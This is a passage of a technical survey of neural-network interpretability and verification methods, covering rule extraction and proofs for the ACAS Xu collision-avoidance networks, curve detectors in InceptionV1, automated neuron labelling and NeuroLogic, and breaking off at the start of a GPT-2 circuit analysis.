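Two recent methods are meant to produce formulas that are both exact and readable. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is x + y − 1 (or 0 if that is negative), and "x or y" is x + y (or 1 if the sum is more than 1). A neuron can compute these exactly if it cuts off its sum at 0 and 1, its weights are all −1, 0 or 1, and its constant has the right value. For example, a neuron with two weights of 1 and a constant of −1 computes "x and y".

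Training normally produces fractional weights, so Leandro tried three methods of turning them into whole numbers, with ten runs each on six data sets. Two of the methods always produced whole numbers, but the resulting neurons often didn't match a logical operation, and the program then had to substitute the closest formula. The third method sometimes failed to produce whole numbers.

Leandro's main example of an exact formula comes from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots. In one run, the network reduced to "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour" and classified 97.2% of the 432 test robots correctly. The average accuracy over the ten runs was 71.4%.

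The true rule in MONK-3 has two parts. A robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. The first part alone is right for 97.2% of the 432 possible robots and wrong for 12, the octagonal ones with green jackets and swords. Leandro writes that the formula captures the true rule and attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise in the data, but the designers of MONK-3 added noise only to the training examples. The network evidently missed the second part of the rule. The formula describes the network correctly, but only a reader who knows the true rule can see what the network failed to learn.

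Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five of 22 inputs, such as blood pressure and the number of narrowed vessels, and is 85% accurate on about 60 test patients. The formula seems to come from outside the main comparison, where all ten runs of the same training method scored 60%, which is what a network that always gave the same answer would score. A doctor can work through the formula by hand, but would have to remember that "and" has an unusual meaning. If three statements are each true to degree 0.6, joining them with "and" gives 0.

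*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) presents a method for turning a network into a weighted sum of small logic trees. The method uses formal concept analysis, a mathematical technique that groups objects by the properties they share. It works only on networks with one layer of ReLU neurons and one output. The inputs must come from a few attributes that people understand, each with a value between 0 and 1.

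The network receives one number for every combination of present and absent attributes, rather than the attributes themselves. If an object has attribute values of 0.8 and 0.1, the number for "first but not second" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Two attributes give four inputs, ten give 1,024, and the 256 pixels of a digit would give 2²⁵⁶. Schmitt also treats regions without training examples as having little relevance to the interpretation, but Lal and Mithal's results suggest that a safety analyst should look there first.

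Both methods restrict the network before or during training, so they are closer to Rudin's proposal to build readable models from the start than to reconstructing an existing network. Neither could make the digit networks readable as they stand, because Leandro's method would require new weights and Schmitt's would require someone to replace the pixels with a few meaningful attributes.

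## Proven rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

An exact decision tree for a ReLU network with 300 neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰ leaves, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An analyst can instead settle for rules that describe part of the network, and use a program to prove each one. Researchers at NASA, Google and two American universities did this for a network that helps drones avoid other aircraft.

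### The ACAS Xu networks

Large airliners must carry a system that warns of collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a new family of such systems, ACAS X. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

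The developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. Neural networks could replace it in less than 3 megabytes. The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of a previous advisory and a value of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network passes the other five inputs through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

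These networks became a standard test for verification programs. They do a real safety task, their inputs have clear meanings, and in 2017 they were about ten times larger than any network earlier programs could verify. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters can rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex, a solver that searches for an input violating a stated property and can prove that none exists. They checked ten properties. Two of them require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder straight ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Another requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers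 still had to decide whether this behaviour was a fault. They later accepted it because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

### From neuron patterns to proven rules

People wrote those ten properties in advance. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced an internal method that finds rules in the network itself. Its later software version has the name Prophecy. The main variant has five steps:

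1. Run the network on many inputs. For each, record which neurons in a chosen layer are on and what answer the network gives.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the answer from this record. Each test in the tree checks whether one neuron is on.
3. Turn each path through the tree into a rule, but only if all the recorded inputs at its leaf get the same answer. The number of inputs at the leaf is the rule's support.
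4. Give the rule to a solver, which looks for any input that meets the condition but gets a different answer. The solver proves the rule, returns a counterexample or runs out of time.
5. If the proof fails, tighten the rule and try again. The first tightening adds the state of every neuron in the layer that is the same for all the supporting inputs. The second copies the layer's whole pattern from a single input. If this fails too, drop the rule.

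Here is a simplified version of an example from the paper. A network has inputs x and y and two ReLU neurons, p = ReLU(x − y) and q = ReLU(x + y). It answers "yes" if 5p is greater than 2q, and "no" otherwise. The program records five inputs:

| x | y | p | q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | on | off | yes |
| 1 | −1 | on | off | yes |
| 1 | 0 | on | on | yes |
| 4 | 3 | on | on | no |
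| 0 | 1 | off | on | no |

The tree tests q first because that separates the answers best. Both inputs with q off get "yes", so the first candidate is "if q is off, the answer is yes". The solver refutes it with x = −1 and y = 0, which turns both neurons off, so 5p and 2q are both zero and the answer is "no". Since p was on for both supporting inputs, the program tightens the rule to "if p is on and q is off, the answer is yes". This rule is true because 5p is positive and 2q is zero. The other branch gives "if q is on and p is off, the answer is no", which the solver also proves. The leaf with both neurons on contains both answers, so the program discards it.

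The lines x = y and x = −y divide the plane into four quarters, and the two proven rules cover the bottom and top quarters. In the left quarter, both neurons are off and the answer is always "no", but the tree has no rule for it because no recorded input lay there. In the right quarter, the answer changes at the line 3x = 7y while both neurons stay on, so no rule based only on which neurons are on can separate the two answers.

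In a deeper network, a rule about a late layer can cover many separate regions of the input space, because different patterns in the early layers may lead to the same pattern later. The program can split such a layer rule into input rules, which also fix the states of the neurons in every earlier layer. Each input rule covers a single region with flat sides.

### How many rules, and how many proofs

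Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to one of the 45 networks, using 384,221 inputs with known advisories. Learning the trees took about 45 seconds per layer. Their reported counts add up to 44,971 candidate rules for the first five layers. A tree sends each input to only one leaf, so adding up the supports of a layer's rules gives that layer's coverage of the recorded inputs.

| Rules | Number | Coverage of recorded inputs | Evidence |
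|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 9,488 | 65% | samples |
| Layer 2 | 6,863 | 67% | samples |
| Layer 3 | 14,047 | 80% | samples |
| Layer 4 | 8,489 | 70% | samples |
| Layer 5 | 6,084 | unclear | samples, and a proof for one rule after tightening |
| Input rules split from that layer-5 rule | 3,600 | 1.4% | proofs for all |

(The coverage for layer 5 is unclear because the printed support for "clear of conflict" is 2.2 million, several times the number of inputs. It is probably a misprint.)

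The reported proof for layer 5 is of a "clear of conflict" rule that originally had a support of about 109,000 inputs, or 28% of the data. The proof took less than five minutes but needed two rounds of tightening, and the final rule fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Gopinath and colleagues don't give the final rule's support. The first kind of tightening can't reduce the support, because it adds only conditions that every supporting input already meets, but the second kind could reduce it a lot. The final rule still covers at least 195 recorded inputs, because a separate proof showed that it applies throughout a region containing them.

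The 3,600 input rules took about a minute each to prove, or 60 hours in total if proved one after another. Together they cover 5,532 recorded inputs, an average of about one and a half per rule. Some other input rules had high support, but the solver could not prove them within 12 hours.

The layer-5 rule also made human-written requirements easier to prove. To show that every input in a region gets "clear of conflict", the solver can prove that all those inputs meet the rule and that any input meeting the rule gets that advisory. For one requirement, these two proofs took seven minutes in total, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof.

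### Translating the rules into distances and speeds

An engineer can't judge a rule that fixes 48 neurons. Gopinath and colleagues therefore looked for a large box inside the region of each input rule, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. In one example, the network advises "clear of conflict" if

- the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away,
- it lies 96 to 144 degrees off the drone's heading,
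- its own heading differs from the drone's by −2.83 radians (about −162 degrees),
- the drone flies at 414 to 507 feet per second, and
- the intruder flies at 300 feet per second.

Experts on the system confirmed that such statements were valid and new to them. Their approval is a judgement about what a collision-avoidance system should do, and it can't replace a proof that the network does it. This matters because Gopinath and colleagues also drew boxes from the input rules that they could not prove, and they don't identify which examples in the main text came from those.

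The example fixes each of two inputs at a single value. At the printed precision, 18 of the 20 boxes from proven rules in the paper's appendix fix at least one input this way. A likely cause is that the program keeps each box within the values of the rule's supporting inputs, and most rules have only one or two such inputs. A relative heading of −2.82 instead of −2.83 would put the case outside the box, although the underlying rule may still apply.

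Another translation starts from one recorded input and drops every value the rule doesn't need. For an intruder 48,608 feet directly behind the drone and heading almost the opposite way, the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. A pilot would understand this rule immediately, but it covers only one distance and one pair of angles.

More readable descriptions cover fewer inputs. The original layer-5 rule applied to 28% of the recorded inputs, but its proven input rules apply to only 1.4%, and most of the printed boxes have zero width in at least one dimension.

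### Rules with only samples behind them

Nearly all of the 44,971 candidates have no reported proof. The program selected only rules that fit every recorded input, so that fit is weak evidence that they hold on other inputs. Many also rest on few inputs. In layer 4, the rules for "clear of conflict" cover an average of 134 inputs each, and those for "weak left" only six. Even if those six were new, independent inputs, their agreement would only rule out failure rates above 39% at 95% confidence.

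Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) show in *Prophecy* that such rules can fail badly. They applied the tool to CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with captions, to predict when it would misclassify cars and trucks. For each of 497 pictures, they recorded 263,168 numbers from one layer. The best rule for predicting that CLIP was right and the best rule for predicting that it was wrong were always correct on the training pictures. On the test pictures, the rule for "right" was correct 67% of the time and the rule for "wrong" 36%.

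The published figures imply that CLIP was right on 100 test pictures and wrong on 49, so a rule that predicted "right" for every picture would also be correct 67% of the time. On these figures, the rules do little better than chance, though Gopinath and colleagues think they show potential. A tree can easily find patterns that fit by accident when it has so many numbers and only about 350 training pictures.

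The 2025 tool can also prove rules, using a newer solver, Marabou. The tool's rules can set limits on activations instead of just requiring neurons to be on or off. On a small network for handwritten digits, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 supported by 4,332 training images. But the proof covers only images whose pixels and activations stay within the ranges found in those supporting images, so another image could satisfy the printed rule without being covered by the proof.

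If that attempt fails, the tool tries a narrower proof, first for the layer's activations on one recorded image and then for that image itself. The proof for the single image always succeeds, but it shows no more than running the network once would. A proof can also be partial. For a rule about the digit 2, the solver ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes. An analyst who reads that a rule is proven should check which inputs and which wrong answers the proof covers.

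### Why proofs can take so long

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, examines how hard it is to check a rule of the form "if the input is in this region, the output is in that one". For ReLU networks the problem is co-NP-complete. This means that if a rule is false, there is a short proof that it is false, which a computer can check quickly. It also means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class co-NP, and no known method solves all problems in that class quickly.

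Wurm proves the hardness by turning logical formulas into networks. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", the network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It computes a value for each bracket that reaches 1 if the bracket is true. It then adds up these values, subtracts one less than the number of brackets, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. If a is 1 and b is 0, both brackets are true and the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If a and b are both 1, the second bracket is false and the output is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

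The rule "the output is always below 1" is therefore false exactly when some choice of a and b makes the formula true. For longer formulas, finding out whether such a choice exists is known to be hard, and a fast program for checking rules would solve that problem quickly. Prophecy's rules set conditions on neurons rather than inputs, but they can express the same limits as Wurm's rules, which apply to inputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a − 1) is off exactly when a is at most 1.

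The result concerns the worst case. Once every neuron's state is known, the network is a linear formula that can be checked quickly. The difficulty lies in the number of possible patterns of states, but solvers can skip most of them. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had set the states of about 10% of the neurons by trial, the remaining states were often determined. Prophecy's input rules fix the states of many neurons in advance, which leaves even fewer to set by trial.

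An analyst can't predict how long a particular proof will take. Katz and colleagues tried to prove on all 45 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the intruder is distant and slow. Although the networks are all the same size, they succeeded on only 41, at an average of nearly three hours each, and ran out of time on the other four, which is not evidence for or against the rule on those networks.

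### Solvers in 2025

Developers of these programs have held an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that seven programs took part in the final evaluation, on 25 sets of problems with up to six hours of running time per set. A program called α,β-CROWN won. ACAS Xu was still one of the problem sets, and its networks were among the smaller ones, with about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million.

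The questions about large image networks are much narrower than those about ACAS Xu. A typical one is whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can change the network's answer, while an ACAS Xu property may cover every encounter beyond a certain distance. One set of image-classification problems used transformers with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because its designers shrank them to make verification feasible. A problem's inclusion in the competition also doesn't mean that any program could solve it.

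A solver may be wrong when it reports that a rule is proven. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, may report that no violation exists after sampling inputs, which its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. The competition discourages mistakes by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one.

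### What true rules leave out

If the proof is sound, a proven rule matches the network on every input it covers, but a list of such rules leaves some inputs uncovered. A TREPAN tree gives an answer for every input, with no guarantee that it matches the network's. The reported proofs of extracted ACAS Xu rules all concern the "clear of conflict" advisory. Engineers can check whether that advisory is safe in each situation the rules describe, but they can't tell from the list whether the network also gives it in a dangerous situation that no rule covers.

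Analysts can prove a requirement even for inputs that the rules don't cover, if the region is limited. One requirement was that the network advise "clear of conflict" for nearly head-on headings at distances of 12,000 to 62,000 feet, unless the intruder was roughly ahead. Reluplex failed to prove this directly in 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues found that the original layer-5 rule covered 5,276 of the 7,618 recorded inputs in the region. They proved the requirement for the patterns of those inputs in about an hour, then split the rest of the region into pieces and ran the solver on each. The slowest piece took 2 hours and 10 minutes, and the requirement held throughout the region. They could do this because the requirement specified the region and the correct advisory.

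Wurm shows that even checking whether a set of rules determines a network's output for every input is co-NP-hard. If the output is a number that varies with the input, no finite set of rules of this form can determine it. For example, the rule "if x is between 1 and 2, the output is between 1 and 2" is true of a network that computes ReLU(x), but many other functions also satisfy it, and narrower ranges rule out only some of them. The exact trees for ReLU networks avoid this limit because their leaves give the output as a formula in x. The limit applies to the scores that ACAS Xu calculates, but not necessarily to the choice among its five advisories.

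The rules also leave out what the neurons represent. The solver can prove that a pattern of 48 neurons guarantees "clear of conflict" without anyone knowing whether one of them responds to distance, closing speed or some unnamed mixture. The experts who reviewed the ACAS Xu rules judged statements about distances, angles and speeds, and were not asked to interpret neurons.

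## What experts inferred about curve detectors in an image classifier

Experts could judge the rules for ACAS Xu because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a rule about single pixels means little. To describe such a network in readable terms, people have to work out what its neurons respond to. One of the most detailed attempts concerns ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into categories. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) concluded that each of the ten responds to curved lines and boundaries at a different orientation. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. The whole network has around 10,000 neurons, according to *Thread*, the research project's overview (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020).

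The ten neurons are in a layer called 3b, a few steps from the pixels. Like the filters in the digit networks, each applies the same weights at many positions, so it produces many activations for one photograph. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that they respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Nobody trained them to detect curves, since the training rewarded only correct categories.

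"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and Cammarata and colleagues separate four claims:

- Causality: the curve itself excites the neuron, not something that often appears with curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neuron has no other meaningful function.
- Family: the neurons together cover all orientations.

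Purity is the hardest property to establish, and it matters most to a safety analyst because the description would be incomplete if a detector had a second function.

### Images that excite a neuron

Feature visualization changes the pixels of an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the program was also set to produce varied images. This is good evidence that curves cause these neurons to activate, because everything in the final image is there to raise the activation. But the method only produces extreme cases, so if a neuron responded most strongly to curves and weakly to something else, the images might show only the curves.

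To study weaker responses, the researchers used photographs and focused on one neuron, 3b:379, which is active in about 11% of cases. The photographs that activated it most strongly had curves at the expected orientation, while those that activated it weakly had curves that were too flat or tilted the wrong way. Curves more than 45 degrees from the expected orientation produced the most negative sums.

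Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so someone who looked only at these might have called it a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph mattered, the researchers calculated the contribution of each neuron in the previous layer by multiplying its activation by the weight connecting it to 3b:379. They then generated pictures of the features that contributed most, and these showed curves.

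Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing orientation and images with no curve. He had sampled equally from each band of activation so that the rare strong responses were well represented. The groups separated clearly by activation, but the neuron also responded to many images in which he had found no curve. In many of these, the contribution pictures showed a faint one. By then he was seeing afterimages of curves and had trouble telling real ones from illusions. The researchers suggest that in these cases the neuron is better than a person at detecting curves.

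The pictures are weak evidence for the researchers' hypothesis, though it may be right. The features in the previous layer that feed the curve neurons are mainly lines and simpler curves, so a picture made from these features will tend to contain lines and curves whatever the photograph shows. And if researchers correct a photograph's label whenever it conflicts with their hypothesis, no photograph can count against it. A stronger check would be to have a second person label the photographs without knowing what the neuron was supposed to detect.

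Strong responses are so rare that in most of the images classed as curves, the neuron responded barely or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues therefore don't report what share of curves the neuron detects. Instead, they weight each activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 800 at one position in 1,000 contributes 0.8 to the neuron's average output, while a weak activation of 10 at one position in ten contributes 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, but a share as large as 45% may also have other causes.

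Even if all 800 images had fitted the label, the zero-disagreement bound would only limit exceptions to less than about 0.4% of images drawn evenly across the bands of activation. Olah and colleagues concede that the evidence doesn't fully rule out a rare second kind of image that excites the neurons.

### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised the activation of neuron 3b:379, a curve detector, to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour and lighting made little difference, which supports the view that the neuron detects curves generally.

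The researchers also drew angles to test whether the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation. It responded when one side of the angle lay where the curve would have been, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled the curve. Activation rose as they gradually rounded off the corner. Straight edges at the right orientation also produced a partial response. The neuron therefore measures how well an outline fits a certain arc, and "curve" is a convenient name for the outlines that fit it best.

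In the drawings, barely visible changes to a curve's orientation or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations. An analyst would not expect this from the description "detects curves at this orientation." Cammarata and colleagues expect that changing individual pixels would cause worse failures.

To test the claim that the neurons form a family, each detecting curves at a different orientation, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As its activation faded, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. But their chart of the family has two large gaps and some smaller ones, so the ten neurons don't quite cover the full circle of orientations by themselves. This is partly because other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill the gaps.

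With drawings, the researchers fully control the input, but they can vary only the properties they think of. If they tested a neuron only on drawn curves and angles, they would never discover that it also responded to fur.

### The weights before and after

The network's weights are evidence that doesn't depend on choosing the right images. Olah and colleagues examined the connections to the curve detectors in layer 3b from simpler curve neurons in the layer before. When an earlier neuron and a later one share an orientation, the strong positive weights between them form an arc, so the later neuron adds up pieces of curve that lie along that arc.

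In a simplified example, five earlier neurons each detect a short piece of line at a different place along an arc, and each has an activation of 1 when its piece is present. The curve neuron gives each a weight of 1 and has a constant of −3. A complete arc produces a sum of 2. A straight line that matches only the middle piece produces −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. With yes/no inputs, the neuron is active only when at least four pieces are present, which is a 4-of-5 test of the kind TREPAN uses.

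Reading the weights is a direct way to check purity, because a second function would need connections to support it. Olah and colleagues found no sign of one, but they found many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. The effects of small weights can add up if enough of the input neurons are active at once.

The connections to later layers also fit the label, since the curve neurons feed neurons labelled as detecting circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. This support is weaker than it seems because researchers labelled those later neurons with much the same methods, and an error in one label can make another look right.

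### Writing the weights by hand

The strongest test was to rebuild the curve neurons from the explanation alone. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial version with handwritten weights. Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that one of the researchers set these weights without looking at the original network, and that the result has about 50,000 parameters. The design follows the inferred algorithm, which combines edge filters into lines, lines into simple curves, and simple curves into the final curves, with positive weights along the shape at each stage.

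The ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, as are many of the neurons that feed them. An explanation of one therefore carries over to the rest, so nobody had to work out 50,000 numbers separately. Shah estimates that this reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

The activations of the handwritten neurons were close to those of the originals on drawn curves of various sizes and orientations. According to Shah, though, the handwritten neurons did not handle colours and textures as the originals do. The inferred algorithm therefore explains how the network finds a curve in a clean drawing, but omits whatever lets the network find curves in photographs.

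The researchers also replaced the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the handwritten ones. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, says this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance but gives no figure. A related list, *Image Model Interpretability*, still treats as open how much performance handwritten curve detectors can recover and whether they can handle colour.

A useful answer would need three accuracies: N for the normal network, R for the network with the curve neurons removed, and H for the network with the handwritten ones. The share of the loss recovered is

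(H − R) / (N − R).

Suppose accuracy is 70% for the normal network (N), 68% with the curve neurons removed (R), and 69.5% with handwritten neurons in their place (H). The handwritten neurons then recover 75% of the loss. But "mostly recovered" is hard to interpret on its own. In this example, the network without any curve neurons already reaches 97% of its normal accuracy, so even a poor replacement would look good. An average over all photographs could also hide a failure on the few that depend on curves. DeepMind (2018) used this kind of deletion to measure how important individual neurons are to image classifiers.

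Successful replacement shows that the inferred algorithm is sufficient for the task, but a different algorithm might do equally well. The evidence from the original weights connects the handwritten version to the network. Causal scrubbing could test that connection further. It replaces activations inside the network with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, and measures whether the output changes. *Image Model Interpretability* lists this test of the curve algorithm as an open problem because images are hard to control precisely enough.

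### How a label can be wrong

Some neurons have no single function. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these images had something subtle in common, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. They call neurons that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic. If the strongest images for such a neuron were all of cats, an expert might label it "cat face" and miss its response to cars.

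Polysemantic neurons also make the weights much harder to read. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the weight between them could serve any of 25 pairs of features. Olah and colleagues suspect that networks spread features across several neurons to represent more features than they have neurons. They call this superposition.

If several neurons share a function, it won't show up in any one of them. A sparse autoencoder can look for such functions. It is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the classifier's early layers and found more curve detectors, which fill gaps in the original family. Experts had noticed the gaps in 2020 but couldn't find these shared features by studying individual neurons.

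An expert can also miss a function they never thought of. People expected an image classifier to contain curve detectors, but not neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Olah and colleagues found such neurons in the early layers and named them high-low frequency detectors. They seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The neurons confused the researchers at first, and less careful researchers might have labeled them "texture" or not labeled them at all.

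Naming a neuron can be a matter of judgement even when the evidence is clear. In the layer after 3b, neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. A simpler account, based on photographs, is that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles and use it as an example of how subjective such labels can be.

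### The same kind of inference on a known design

Experts can't measure how often their labels for InceptionV1's neurons are wrong, because nobody has the true list of the neurons' functions, but they can measure such errors for a machine that people designed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors that let them read every wire and remove any part. They studied three behaviours, the start-up phases of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

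Jonas and Kording first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. If they tested every transistor, that leaves 385 whose removal stopped one or two of the games. These transistors carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need during start-up and another doesn't. Jonas and Kording therefore reject the label "Donkey Kong transistors", which an analyst who didn't know the design might give to some of them.

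They then compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. For a few transistors the two were strongly related, much as a neuron's activity can be tuned to some property of an image. In the five examples they show, the transistor's job has no direct connection with brightness. The relationship probably arose because the transistor's activity and the brightness both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

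Other methods gave a mixture of true and false results. One analysis, meant to infer which parts of the chip influence others, correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran the game Pitfall. Another analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and correctly linked some of them to the chip's clock and to its switching between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording say this reveals little about how the chip processes information.

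They raise the objection themselves that a chip is not a brain. It isn't a trained network either. A processor follows instructions from memory, so much of what distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall is in the game's program, and studying the transistors alone could not reveal it. A trained classifier has no separate program, and everything it has learned is in its weights. But the chip should be easier to study in some respects, because it has only one type of transistor and engineers divided it into modules with clear purposes.

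The curve study also had better methods than the chip study for some questions. Jonas and Kording only recorded the brightness that each game produced. Cammarata and colleagues chose their images and tested the neurons on drawn curves, so changes elsewhere in a game or photograph couldn't explain the responses to those curves. Jonas and Kording believe removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. The drawn curves come close to doing that for a neuron.

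The chip results are most relevant to labels that depend on recorded activity or on ablation alone. They also support the handwritten test as the right kind of standard. Jonas and Kording suggest that people understand a part of a system when they can describe it accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part.

### Labels written by language models

Labeling ten neurons this way takes months, so people can't label a whole network. It is faster to give a language model the inputs that activate a neuron most, along with the activations, and ask it for a short description. A second model then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on other inputs. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

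This automates the labelling but can repeat the mistake with the clocks. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 800 on ten of 1,000 image patches, 20 on another 100 and zero on the rest. Eight of the ten strongest patches show clocks, and two of the patches with zero activation also show clocks. The language model labels the neuron "clocks", and the second model predicts a high activation for all ten clock patches and none for the others.

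The label accounts for only eight of the 110 patches that activate the neuron, despite a high correlation of about 0.8. It misses the other 102, or 93%, and wrongly predicts a response to the two clocks. The correlation hardly reflects the missed cases because it gives most weight to the largest activations. An analyst should therefore ask for separate counts of false and missed cases, on inputs that produce weak responses as well as strong ones.

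Neither count shows whether the named property causes the activation. Testing that requires changing only that property of the input, as Cammarata and colleagues did with drawn curves.

### NeuroLogic and the step where names enter

A label for one neuron doesn't explain how the network reaches a decision. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a three-phase internal method that combines many neurons into rules for a whole class of images.

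The first phase, distilling, looks for neurons that stay in the same state across inputs of the same class. If one input produces the pattern on, off, on, off in four neurons and another produces on, on, on, off, their shared pattern is on, either, on, off. With many inputs, the program accepts a neuron's state as typical of the class if a set share of the inputs, such as 95%, produce it.

In the decoding phase, the program goes back one layer and selects the neurons that contribute most to the typical ones. It measures contribution as Cammarata and colleagues did, by multiplying activation by weight, and averages the result over the inputs. For each selected neuron, it finds the threshold that best separates the class from the others. Each threshold gives a statement that is true or false for any input, such as "neuron 12 is above 0.7", which Geng and colleagues call a hidden predicate.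 The program combines these predicates into rules such as "if P1, P2 and P3 are all true, or P4 is true, the answer is dog".

The last phase, grounding, connects the predicates to the input. In a small network with named inputs, each predicate becomes a limit on a weighted sum of those inputs, or a set of ranges if the data suit that form. ResNet, a much deeper image classifier, passes the pixels through too many steps for this to work, so the program instead searches each image for regions whose removal turns a predicate from true to false. It collects such regions from many images and shows them to a person, who decides what they have in common and names the predicate. One resulting rule is that ResNet classifies an image as a dog if the image shows a nose, legs and ears.

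A person adds names only at this step. Every earlier step uses quantities that a program can compute, and an analyst can measure the fidelity of a rule about P1, P2 and P3 in the usual way. Once the person replaces P2 with "ears", the rule contains an expert inference, and the earlier fidelity figure no longer applies to it. If each of three names matches its predicate on 90% of images, and the errors are independent, all three match on only 0.9³, or about 73%, of images, however faithful the original rule was.

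The removal test shows that the network needed a region of a particular photograph, but not which property of that region it needed. A patch containing an ear also contains fur, an outline and some background. To check whether "ear" is the right name for the predicate, people who don't know the network's answers could mark which photographs show ears, and an analyst could compare their marks with the predicate, including on photographs that aren't of dogs.

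The dog rule shows why those other photographs matter. Cats also have noses, legs and ears, so the rule as written would classify most pictures of cats as dogs. If the rule does tell the two animals apart when applied to the predicates themselves, at least one predicate must respond to something more specific than its name suggests.

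## A circuit in GPT-2 and the tests of its completeness

A language model is also a classifier, whose input is a piece of text and whose classes are the roughly 50,000 tokens that could come next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reconstructed how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, makes one such choice. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should choose "Mary". The researchers named the function of each part they found, as others had done for curve detectors. They also devised numerical tests of whether they had found every part, and their circuit failed the hardest one.

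### Attention heads

The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong name. Each extra point multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 2.7. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

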